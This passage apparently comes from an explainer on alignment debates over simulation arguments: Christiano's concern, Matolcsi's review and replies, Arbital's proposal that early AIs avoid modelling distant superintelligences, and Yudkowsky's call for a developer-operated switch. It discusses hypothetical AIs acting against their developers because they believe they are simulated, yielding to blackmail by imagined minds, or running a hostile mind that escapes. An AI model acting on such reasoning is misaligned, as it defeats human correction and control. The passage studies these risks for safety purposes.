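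Someone who replied to the review objected that this reasoning was too strange to move a human. He said that no argument about other universes would persuade him to stab his family, and that an AI could be built to pause and consult people whenever an abstract argument conflicted with its ordinary motives. The reviewer answered that people do act counterintuitively because of beliefs about heaven and hell. The reviewer added that an AI would never do anything if it paused at every small conflict, but that if it tolerated some conflict, it might act on the argument because it could be almost certain that it was in a simulation.

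Christiano's original version of the argument doesn't apply to present systems because their computation is limited, but that limit may not protect a future system that can reason about simulators in the abstract. Matolcsi himself says that the issue probably won't matter in practice in the intermediate term, and that there are more ordinary reasons why a truthful forecaster is hard to build and dangerous to rely on.

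### An AI that doesn't think about distant minds

*Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, the alignment wiki where Yudkowsky's article appeared, proposes that the first advanced AIs shouldn't think about alien civilisations at all. An AI that did might conclude that it is a copy, or give in to blackmail by a superintelligence it had only imagined. It might model a hostile mind in so much detail that it was in effect running one, which could then escape. It might also mistreat the aliens if it modelled them in enough detail for them to have experiences. No known task for an AI with limited aims requires it to think about alien civilisations.

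According to the entry, the restriction would be hard to build in because a capable AI might come across the subject while considering an innocent question, such as why humans have never detected aliens. One reply called the worry about hostile imagined minds unconvincing. It argued that an AI with enough computing power to imagine such a mind in dangerous detail would already have to judge which of its own thoughts were safe to pursue, so developers would need to solve that more general problem anyway. The response to this argument was that a powerful AI might be safe only because its goals keep it from using most of its abilities, while a hostile mind inside it would have no such limits.

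In the discussion below Arbital's copy of Yudkowsky's article, a commenter who was evidently Christiano wrote that it seemed futile to stop a sophisticated AI from considering what humans can easily imagine, and that he preferred to limit the damage. If the AI only occasionally makes a mistake because it suspects a simulation, people can correct each mistake, provided that a small number of them can't cause a disaster. That condition is demanding because many systems might make the same mistake at once. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes, but he would call that a failure to learn, because the AI should have noticed the pattern after the hundredth time the simulators didn't appear.

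The reply to him was that the AI might be right. If a distant superintelligence were running a million copies of the AI, most instances that believed they were copies would be correct, and a method that removes only false beliefs wouldn't help the original. Yudkowsky therefore recommends giving the AI at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on what it believes about its surroundings, such as a switch its developers can press.
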